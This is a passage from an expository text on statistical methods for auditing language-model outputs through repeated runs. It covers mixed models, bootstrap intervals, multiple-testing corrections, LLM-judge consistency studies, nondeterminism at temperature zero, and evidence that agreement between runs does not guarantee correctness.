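In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on these problems, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The same average can estimate both, but the two estimates need different intervals, as with the intervals of 0.60 to 0.73 and 0.51 to 0.82 for the CV prompts.

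The report proposes generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. In a simple version for the CV audit, each prompt has its own value of q, given by

ln(q/(1 − q)) = m + u

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A, which is zero when q is one half. The term m is the language model's general lean, and u is the effect of the particular prompt. In the statistical model, the prompt effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the software estimates m and the spread of that distribution from all the runs together. Five runs on one prompt share the same u, so they don't count as five independent pieces of evidence about m.

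The value of q at u = 0 describes a typical prompt, and it is usually further from one half than the average q over all prompts. An auditor who wants the average has to calculate q for the whole range of prompt effects and average the results.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the mixed model with two simpler methods on GPQA-Diamond. All three gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the intervals were widest using only the simple average, narrower when the calculation accounted for several runs per question, and narrowest with the mixed model. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method's intervals were much too wide. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a real difference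 on the benchmark may not hold for similar questions.

The mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumptions about how questions vary. The software can check some of these assumptions against the data, but with only 24 prompts the check would be weak.

Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation within them. A group of models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Results on individual questions were more consistent in the penguin task, and its questions differed more from one another. By the variance formula, extra runs would therefore be more useful for "Formal Fallacies" and extra questions more useful for "Penguins in a Table".

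### Cluster bootstrap and HiBayES

The cluster bootstrap avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution of prompt effects. The auditor draws 24 prompts at random from the original 24, with replacement, keeps all five runs of each prompt drawn, and averages the results. The auditor repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. For the CV prompts, the interval is about 0.52 to 0.80, a little narrower than the t-test's. With so few prompts, the bootstrap tends to understate the uncertainty slightly.

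Engineers at Indeed, a job-search company, compared several kinds of bootstrap in simulations with a true single-run accuracy of 70%. With 200 inputs and five runs each, the cluster bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true value 95.2% of the time. When they replaced the five runs with their most frequent answer before resampling, the interval never contained the true value. The most frequent of five answers was right more often than a single answer, so the interval estimated the accuracy of a five-run vote.

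Some analysts also resample the runs within each prompt. In Indeed's simulations, this made the intervals too wide, with a coverage of 98.9%, because it counts the run-to-run noise almost twice. Zhou and colleagues found that the same method widened their intervals by less than 5%. The results differ because the within-prompt correlation was only about 0.025 in Indeed's simulation, while little of the variation in Zhou and colleagues' data came from the runs.

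HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, is a Bayesian version of the mixed model. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed it for evaluations with several levels, such as runs within questions and questions within subjects, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its main feature is partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, most strongly when the group has little data.

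A simpler hierarchical model, in which the values of q follow a beta distribution, can illustrate this for the CV prompts. The distribution that matches their average and a correlation of 0.47 has parameters of about 0.75 and 0.38. With this as the prior, the estimate of q is 0.94 for a prompt with five votes out of five and 0.12 for one with no votes. About 70% of prompts would have a q above one half.

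Such statistical models use the data efficiently, but they cannot make up for having too few prompts. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of beta distributions to five runs on each of 30 mathematics problems. They used the fits to predict, for instance, how often a language model would solve a problem 60 times in a row. The intervals were still 25 to 30 percentage points wide.

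In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A very wide interval can contain a narrow one even when the models are quite different, so an auditor with little data could wrongly conclude that they are equivalent. A margin chosen in advance is a safer standard for equivalence.

### Testing many prompts separately

Each test across prompts gives one p-value for one claim. If the auditor instead tests each prompt separately and reports those with a significant lean, false positives accumulate. Suppose a model has no lean on any of 12 prompts, and the auditor runs each one six times. A unanimous vote is significant on the two-sided binomial test, and there is a 32% chance that at least one prompt will produce a unanimous vote.

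The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. With 12 prompts, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042. A unanimous vote in n runs has a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5ⁿ. This is 0.0078 for eight runs and 0.0039 for nine, so even a unanimous vote needs at least nine runs to be significant. It needs ten runs if there are 24 prompts and twelve if there are 100.

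The correction also makes real leans harder to detect. If q is 0.8 on one of the 12 prompts, all nine runs favor A only 13% of the time. With 20 runs, at least 17 must favor A for a significant result, and the test detects the lean 41% of the time, compared with 80% without the correction.

No single prompt in the 24-prompt audit can show a significant lean, because five runs are too few even before any correction for multiple tests. But 12 of the 24 votes were unanimous. A model with q = 0.5 on every prompt would average only 1.5 unanimous votes, and its probability of producing 12 or more would be about 5 in a billion. The auditor can therefore be almost certain that the model has a lean on some of these prompts, but can't prove it for any particular one.

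An auditor who can accept a few false positives among many findings can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the k smallest significant. With 12 prompts and eight runs each, two unanimous votes would both be significant, because each has a p-value of 0.0078, which is below 0.05 × 2/12, or 0.0083. Neither would be significant under the Bonferroni correction. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to its main tests, which use mixed models with a separate effect for each prompt. It labels its other analyses exploratory and leaves them uncorrected.

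Trying several tests on the same data creates the same problem. Kübler and colleagues combine their benchmarks in three ways. They pool all the questions, look for the largest standardised loss on any one benchmark, and merge the separate p-values by Fisher's method. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which could in theory raise the false positive rate to 15%. A version of Llama with 8-bit weights had a pooled p-value of 0.21 but a Fisher p-value of 0.013. The Fisher result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests, since 3 × 0.013 is 0.039.

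HiBayES estimates all the effects together in one model, so Luettgau and colleagues argue that it needs no such correction. Partial pooling pulls extreme results towards the average, which produces fewer exaggerated findings. But how far it pulls them depends on the priors and the data, and pooling does not guarantee a 5% limit on false positives. An auditor who has promised that limit still needs to correct for the number of tests or check the error rate by simulation.

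## Experiments that repeat the same query

An auditor can find out how many runs a question needs by making far more than an ordinary audit would and checking how often a smaller number gives the same result. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, did this for language models used as judges, which compare two answers to a request and pick the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank models, often after a single run.

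### Fifty runs of each comparison

Yagubyan put together 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, mathematics and ethics, and paired an answer from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o for each task. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and could answer A, B or tie. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary pairs. Both judges are small, older models from the same company.

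The study's main measure is the flip rate, the fraction of runs that disagree with the most frequent verdict. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. Few items were close to this average. By the paper's item-by-item list, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on 11 items, and its flip rate was above 20% on 8 others. (The summary table counts only 8 items without flips, but the average matches the list.)

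Yagubyan takes the average flip rate to mean that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun. This is too low, because the original run may itself have given the minority verdict. If there are two possible verdicts and an item's flip rate is f, two runs disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). Averaged over GPT-4o-mini's items, this probability is about 18%.

High flip rates also need careful interpretation. Over 50 runs, a judge equally likely to say A or B will have an average flip rate of 44%, not 50%, because chance usually puts one verdict ahead. GPT-4o-mini had four items at 44% or 46%, about what coin tosses would produce. The highest rate in the study, 56%, was possible only because there were three verdicts; with two, the rate can't exceed 50%. On that item, GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent verdict was "tie", with 22 of the 50 votes.

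### Randomised order and the position-bias test

Yagubyan randomised which answer came first in each run. Each order is a different prompt with its own q, so the 50 runs on an item were about 25 runs on each of two prompts. The flip rate therefore mixes sampling noise with any effect of the order. For example, a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first is completely predictable, but its flip rate will be about 50% if the auditor records which answer won and zero if the auditor records which position won.

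The paper is inconsistent about which of these it recorded. Its table of position bias defines A as the answer shown first, while its section on limitations defines A as GPT-4o-mini's answer. The item list fits the second definition better. On one reasoning task, both judges chose B in all 50 runs. If B meant the answer shown second, both judges would have picked the second answer every time, whichever model wrote it. It seems more likely that both preferred GPT-4o's answer.

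This matters for the study's best-known result, a "first-position bias" in GPT-4o-mini. A won the vote on 21 of the 29 items, and Yagubyan applied a sign test to these 29 majorities. If A and B were equally likely to win each vote, the probability of 21 or more wins for A would be 0.012, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.024. The test concerns the share of items that A wins, not how often the judge picks A. If A means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the result would show that the judge tended to prefer answers from its own model, not that it had a position bias. Yagubyan mentions this preference as a possible confounder.

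GPT-4.1-mini's majority vote was for A on 17 items, for B on 9 and for a tie on 3. Yagubyan's p-value of 0.458 counts the ties as losses for A. Dropping them, as a sign test usually does, gives 0.17. Yagubyan concludes that the two judges differ in position bias, but a significant result for one judge and a non-significant result for the other do not establish a difference. GPT-4o-mini alone had a majority for A on five items, and GPT-4.1-mini alone had one on a single item. McNemar's test on this 5 to 1 split gives a p-value of 0.22.

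The paper also reports "significant position bias" on 24 individual items for each judge, meaning that the 50 votes on each of these items departed significantly from an even split, in either direction. GPT-4o-mini favoured A on 18 of its 24 items and B on the other 6. This is good evidence that it leaned towards A or B on most items, and 23 of the 24 results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 29 tests.

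At temperature zero, with ten runs per item, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's hardware and software. But if the order was still random, as it was in the main experiment, they could also come from a judge whose verdict changes with the order but is always the same for a given order. One item had a flip rate of 50%, the rate expected from a judge that always chooses the same position.

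Yagubyan also tried a second prompt template on ten items, with 20 runs per template. The winning verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be noise, because the vote on an evenly balanced item can change even when the prompt stays the same, and the study did not rerun the first template to check for this. The second template also told the judge to think step by step, so the templates differed in more than wording.

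### Agreement with the 50-run majority

Yagubyan tested how many runs a vote needs by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of runs from the 50 and checking whether their majority matched the majority of all 50. The table shows how many runs are needed for a given average rate of agreement.

| Items | Runs for 90% agreement | Runs for 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 items with flip rates below 10% | 1 | 3 |
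| 15 items with flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

The paper's abstract says the requirement rises from 11 runs to 15 on difficult items, but 15 runs achieve only 90% agreement on those items, not 95%.

The overall figure of 11 runs is an average over very different items. If the judge picks A with probability 0.97, a single run matches the long-run majority 97% of the time. If the probability is 0.54, the majority of 11 runs matches it only 61% of the time, and 95% agreement would take about 420 runs. An auditor who makes 11 runs on every item will make more than needed on the easy items and learn little about the hard ones.

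The reference majority is also uncertain, because it comes from the same 50 runs as the smaller sets. If q is 0.54, a new set of 50 runs would favour A only about 71% of the time, counting half of the ties. The comparison leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the original 50-run result as fixed. The paper does not state whether the runs were drawn with replacement. Without replacement, agreement would have to be 100% at 50 runs, which contradicts the last entry in the table.

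A small number of runs can match the reference majority without being statistically significant. On an easy item, three runs will nearly always match the majority of 50 runs, but even three unanimous votes have a two-sided p-value of 0.25. A majority of 50 runs can also be insignificant. Five of GPT-4o-mini's 29 majorities had fewer than the 33 votes needed for significance, and the two closest, at 27 to 23, each have a p-value of 0.67.

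Agreement between runs also does not show that a verdict is correct. If a judge prefers the worse answer in all 50 runs, any single run will match the majority verdict, and both will be wrong. Yagubyan's study describes minority verdicts as "incorrect" when it estimates that a benchmark of 100 questions would contain about 14 errors. Because the study has no human verdicts or other standard of correctness, this number estimates only how often verdicts differ from the majority.

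The judges also scored each answer separately, 50 times. The two answers' scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, with no significant overall difference between A and B. Yagubyan concludes that forced comparisons can produce confident verdicts even when the answers barely differ. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the overall test can miss preferences that run in opposite directions on different items, and scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a difference. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of only 0.12, and a gap of 0.36 on a single item could well be real.

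Yagubyan recommends at least 10 runs at temperature zero, 20 for publication and 50 for important decisions. But this advice is based on agreement rates from runs at temperature 1, and repeated runs at temperature zero may add very little.

### Stable verdicts with unstable explanations

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) found far more consistent verdicts. Shergadwala, who works at the human resources software company Workday, tested whether models could check texts against written instructions. Four models wrote performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. The same four then judged all 320 texts against lists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review had at most 200 words or a constructive tone. Each judge assessed each text 90 times at temperature zero.

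Average agreement between runs was 99.3% or higher for every type of question. The judges also had to justify each verdict, and the justifications varied much more. Shergadwala's software extracted the central number, quotation or claim from each justification, grouped those with nearly the same meaning and measured the share in the largest group. The table gives this share for some of the questions.

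| Question | Justifications in the largest group |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the review's tone constructive? | 71% |
| Does the review include two project examples word for word? | 96% |
| Does the section on growth begin with the required phrase? | 99% |

A judge can count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and correctly pass the text both times if it is well under the limit. Since a text has only one word count (apart from small differences over what counts as a word), most of the judges' counts must have been wrong. The low figures for questions of style are harder to interpret. A judge that supports the same opinion with a different example each time is not necessarily wrong, and the grouping was strict enough to separate justifications that differed slightly in wording.

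The number of runs also affects this measure. With five runs, the largest group always contains at least 20% of the justifications. For the 200-word question, the largest group contained an average of 33% of the justifications with five runs and 19% with 90.

Temperature is one of several design differences that could explain why these verdicts were so much more stable than Yagubyan's. If a model gives A a probability of 0.51 and B 0.49, it will answer A about half the time at temperature 1 but nearly always at temperature 0. A unanimous vote at temperature 0 can therefore come from a very slight preference.

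The tasks also differed in difficulty. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were nearly equal, whereas many of Shergadwala's texts were probably far from the line between pass and fail, because capable models had written them to follow the instructions that the judges were checking. A judge that always answers yes would also be perfectly consistent. Shergadwala did not measure accuracy and raises this possibility for the questions of style. High agreement means little when nearly all verdicts are the same. If 99.8% of verdicts were yes, two verdicts drawn at random from different texts would agree 99.6% of the time.

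Finally, Shergadwala's judges saw the same text in the same order in every run, which removes the variation that random order may have added to Yagubyan's results. Neither study varied these factors one at a time on the other's task, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### How reliability depends on the questions

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how many runs an audit of brand recommendations needs. The analysis uses the logarithm of the number of brands in each answer. It measures reliability as the share of variation in the prompts' averages that comes from real differences between prompts and not from noise between runs. If V is the variance between prompts, W the variance between runs of one prompt and R the number of runs per prompt, reliability is

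G = V / (V + W/R)

Żatuchin applied this formula to two very different sets of prompts.

| Data | V | W | G with 5 runs | Runs needed for G = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 different questions, three models | 0.414 | 0.080 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Five versions of one gift question, Gemini | 0.006 | 0.082 | 0.27 | 56 |

The noise between runs is almost identical in the two rows. Reliability is high for the 250 questions because they differ greatly from one another, so even a rough average is enough to tell them apart. The five gift prompts, which differ in who receives the gift, have nearly the same average, and five runs are too few to tell them apart. The estimate of G for the gift prompts is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52, so the required number of runs could be as low as 19 and has no upper limit.

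Setting G to 0.8 and solving for R gives R = 4W/V. Żatuchin recommends estimating V and W for the comparison of interest from a pilot of about ten runs per prompt, then using this rule. The rule is sensible for ranking prompts, but it does not give the number of runs needed to detect a lean on a single prompt, because V depends on the other prompts in the audit.

An audit can also be highly reliable and have very low power. Żatuchin simulated audits that compare two prompts, such as gifts for a husband and for a wife, with five runs of each. The effect was large by the usual convention, since an answer to one prompt was 47 percentage points more likely than an answer to the other to contain the higher number of brands. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the counts, detected this difference in only 15% to 19% of audits. Ten runs per prompt raised the power to between 43% and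 63%, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. With three runs per prompt, the test can never be significant at the 5% level. There are only 20 ways to divide six ranks into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original recommended 5 to 7 runs for exploration, 10 to 12 for confirmation and 15 to 20 for rigorous work, based on reliabilities of 0.58 with five runs, 0.74 with ten and 0.81 with fifteen. But the analysis code had replaced the real data with synthetic data, so those reliabilities did not describe any model. Some other results came from a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer. Żatuchin recalculated the results and withdrew the recommendations.

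Żatuchin is also chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product, and collected all five main datasets, so outside evidence is useful. The paper includes a preregistered test on three datasets from other researchers, in which variances from the first ten runs predicted the reliability of averages to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cases. These three datasets cover political questionnaires and benchmarks, so they support the formula but not the specific results about brands.

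The paper argues that separate answers are not independent, partly because each token depends on the tokens before it. But that dependence is within a single answer and does not by itself link one answer to another. Conditions on the provider's server are a more serious threat to independence, especially at temperature zero.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Answers can vary even at temperature zero because the tokens' scores can change slightly between runs. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

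Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that differences between answers to the same query do not come mainly from the processor adding the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation. Multiplying one row on its own did give a different result from multiplying it as part of a larger matrix, because the software divides up the additions differently for different sizes.

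A provider's server processes requests from many users in batches. When demand changes, the batch size changes too, and this alters the order in which the server adds numbers. The server would give the same output for the same complete batch, but a user cannot control the other requests in it.

These rounding differences matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. A tiny change cannot reverse the order of two tokens whose scores are far apart. Long answers contain more near-ties, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models.

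Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports that the runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. Texts with different wording can contain the same verdict, so the number of different texts can overstate how much the verdicts vary. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant software with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all the outputs were identical. The new versions were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test.

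LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models. Reusing stored calculations from earlier text can also make answers diverge, even without batching. This happened in the experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), which sent every request alone. Reuse changes how many tokens the model processes in one step, which changes the order of additions.

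At temperature zero, q therefore depends partly on server conditions. Ten calls sent at the same moment may share those conditions, or even a batch, so their errors may be correlated. The binomial test would then overstate the evidence, and ten calls that return identical answers now might return mixed answers an hour later. Spreading the calls over time gives a better picture of how the service behaves.

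### How large the variation is

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings that should have produced identical outputs. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task. The 15% figure is the largest difference among many combinations of model and task, and typical differences were much smaller. Żatuchin reanalysed the data and found some variation in every combination, but it was tiny compared with the differences between tasks. Kübler and colleagues found that only 1.31% of scores changed in identical reruns of Llama.

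An overall success rate can stay stable while results on individual items change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5, whose temperature users cannot set. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

Some variation comes from changes to the prompt that the auditor cannot see. Providers often add the current date to the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models with every date in 2024 and changed nothing else. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics problems, although the multiple-choice questions did not depend on the date. These are extremes over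 a whole year, so two randomly chosen days would usually differ by less. No date was consistently better across models or tasks.

The researchers also compared several sources of variation using Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy as a percentage of the average accuracy.

| What changed | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Date | 0.78% |
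| Wording of the system prompt | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor | 0.48% |

The differences between these figures are small, and some are based on only three settings, so the ranking is uncertain. Batch size still had about as large an effect as a deliberate change to the prompt.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1 at temperature zero, with reasoning switched off, running three benchmarks twice a day for a week in December 2025. Scores from the same day were always identical, but scores from different days varied by up to 4%, as if each date were a different prompt. An auditor who made all the runs on one day would have concluded that the results were perfectly repeatable.

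Providers also change the models and the software that runs them. *PromptResponse* (2026) recounts a well-known case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Recording a dated model version guards against some of these changes, but a provider can alter batching, safety filters or numerical precision without changing the version name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint" with its responses to help users notice such changes.

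Drift can occur within a single study. Żatuchin reanalysed 100 rounds of political questions put to ChatGPT under different personas. In 16% of the combinations of question and persona, the answers in the first 50 rounds differed significantly from those in the last 50. None of the 180 combinations that used politically neutral questions showed this change. An auditor can check for drift by recording the time of each run and testing the early verdicts against the late ones. With only five runs in each half, though, the test would detect only very large shifts.

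## Whether a stable majority is a correct one

A model can give the same wrong answer in every run. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on eligibility rules with several layers of exceptions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both ruled an eligible person ineligible in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all three.

### Errors that remain after any number of runs

Suppose the right answer to a factual question is B, but a model answers A with probability 0.9. The vote share for A varies around 0.9 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.095 for ten runs and 0.0095 for a thousand. More runs reduce this variation but don't change the model's probability of answering A, so the majority answer becomes more likely to be wrong.

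The binomial p-value also shrinks as runs are added. If A gets exactly 90% of the votes, the two-sided p-value is 0.021 with ten runs, 0.0004 with twenty and about 4 in a billion with fifty. The test correctly detects that the model leans strongly towards A. But the calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the p-value would be the same if A were right.

In a bias audit such as the CV example, the auditor hopes to detect a persistent error. Such an error becomes a problem when the auditor treats the majority answer as the truth, for instance by using a model to label data or to judge which of two answers is better.

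Independent runs do not prevent such errors. Suppose a model always gives the right answer on 70% of questions and always gives the same wrong answer on the other 30%. Every five-run vote is unanimous, and 70% of them are right. With p = 0.7, List's formula gives a 98.6% probability that a 5–0 vote is right. The formula fails here because it assumes that every question has the same p.

### Agreement and correctness in 265,000 runs

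Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement predicts correctness. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course ran three GPT-4.1 models on AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They ran each question 50 times in each set-up, for 265,000 runs in total. Ding defined agreement as the share of the 50 runs that gave the most frequent answer.

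The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark. All twelve correlations were positive, so agreement gives some information about whether the majority is correct. These figures understate the relationship a little, because a majority can only be right or wrong. If half of the majorities were right and no two questions had the same agreement, the correlation would be only 0.87 even when every correct majority had higher agreement than every wrong one.

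The table shows four of the GPQA results.

| Model | Wrong majorities, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong majorities among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Keeping only the answers with high agreement lowered GPT-4.1's error rate only slightly, from 52% to 48%. It helped more with GPT-4.1 mini, although the larger model's answers agreed with each other more often. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, since Ding found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer.

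The errors often recurred when different people ran the same question. For 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, everyone who ran the question got at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of runs correct. The participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors were not tied to one wording. Other answers depended on the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions.

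The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and are not reasoning models, so the exact error rates probably don't apply to current systems. The participants did not record which model versions they used, so Ding repeated part of the experiment with recorded versions, using 48 questions and 20 runs of each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed across runs more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (89% against 82% on average), and the majority answer was correct on 48% of the questions for both models. The correlation between agreement and correctness was again lower for GPT-4.1, but the difference was not significant.

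A check on newer Claude models produced similar results. With ten runs on each of 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions, and 36% of those majorities were wrong. The error rate at this level of agreement was 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Ding calls this check exploratory, partly because the temperature could not be controlled. Sonnet's overall lead over Opus was only about two questions.

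Asking a second model does not catch every error, because different models can make the same mistake. On 15 of the questions, GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would have produced about 5 matches, given how often each model picked each wrong option.

### Why the wrong answers agree

Runs could agree on a wrong answer because the model has a fixed preference for it, which would recur even if the runs were independent. They could also agree because they depend on one another, which would violate the binomial test's assumption of independence. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement* to see how much of the agreement a fixed preference could explain.

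For each set of 50 runs with a wrong winner, the researchers used other sets on the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated sets of independent votes with these probabilities and kept those with a wrong winner. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's wrong winners had on average about 86% of the votes in the real sets and about 79% in the simulated ones, so the simulated share was 92% of the real one. Across the GPT-4.1 models and prompt styles, this ratio ranged from 81% to 93% on GPQA and from 59% to 78% on AIME.

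The participants used different prompts, and each prompt may have produced its own preference, so the remainder does not prove that the runs were dependent. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between sets of runs, the simulations produced more agreement on AIME than the real data contained.

They also ran five open-weight models under one fixed procedure, with four sets of 32 runs per question. In these runs, a fixed preference reproduced 100% to 106% of the agreement, and the excess over 100% matched the expected estimation error. An auditor can therefore meet every assumption of the binomial test and still get a nearly unanimous wrong answer. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different procedure, so the comparison cannot show whether those models behave differently from the open-weight ones.

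### How often voting lowers accuracy

Majority voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counted how often this happens on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The study drew 64 runs per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-run vote with that of a single run.

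Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. With four options, the right answer can win a large vote with a probability of just over 25%, so voting can add almost 75 percentage points. It can lower accuracy by at most about 50 points, because a right answer that loses a large vote has a probability of at most 50%. The largest changes in the study were gains of 66 and 70 points and losses of 47 and 46.

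The headline percentages also count every loss, however small. If a model answers a question correctly in 3% of single runs but never after voting, that question counts as harmed by voting. The average is more useful to someone deciding whether to use voting, and here it slightly favoured voting.

Bahuguna also measured how often the most frequent answer was right at different levels of agreement.

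| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement was a useful sign of correctness for Qwen, though almost half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. It was not a useful sign for Llama, but Llama's highest-agreement group contains only 35 questions, and the model's single-run accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

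These models are small and do not reason at length, so the results may not extend to current reasoning models. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

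Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most of eight runs were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. On problems that a model mostly got right, voting produced a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time. A stable majority from a reasoning model is therefore more likely to be correct, but when the model is wrong, disagreement between its runs is less likely to expose the error.

### Thirty-six votes for the losing design

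In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested a model on questions whose answers came from real experiments. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and measures which one performs better. Dooskin's team at Squoosh, which sells AI tools for evaluating web pages, showed Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of both versions and asked which had won. The team collected 16 to 20 votes from the model on each test and balanced the order of the images.

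In one test, all 36 votes across two panels backed an interactive sign-up process, but the plain sign-up page had won by a statistically significant margin. If the votes are treated as 36 independent runs of one prompt, their two-sided p-value is about 3 in 100 billion.

Across all 330 tests, the model agreed with the real winners slightly more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the 150 tests with statistically significant outcomes, kappa was 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.26. That interval includes 0, so the evidence that the model can predict winners is inconclusive.

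After seeing the data, the team examined four thresholds for the strength of the majority. At one of them, a vote of at least 80 to 20, kappa on the significant tests was 0.31, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.56, which made stronger majorities look more reliable at first.

A preregistered check then used 109 other tests and counted only the 33 unanimous votes, of which 25 were right. Always choosing the new version of the page would have been right 31 times, and kappa was −0.10. The team had calculated in advance that a firm conclusion would need about 140 unanimous votes, so it reported this result as inconclusive too.

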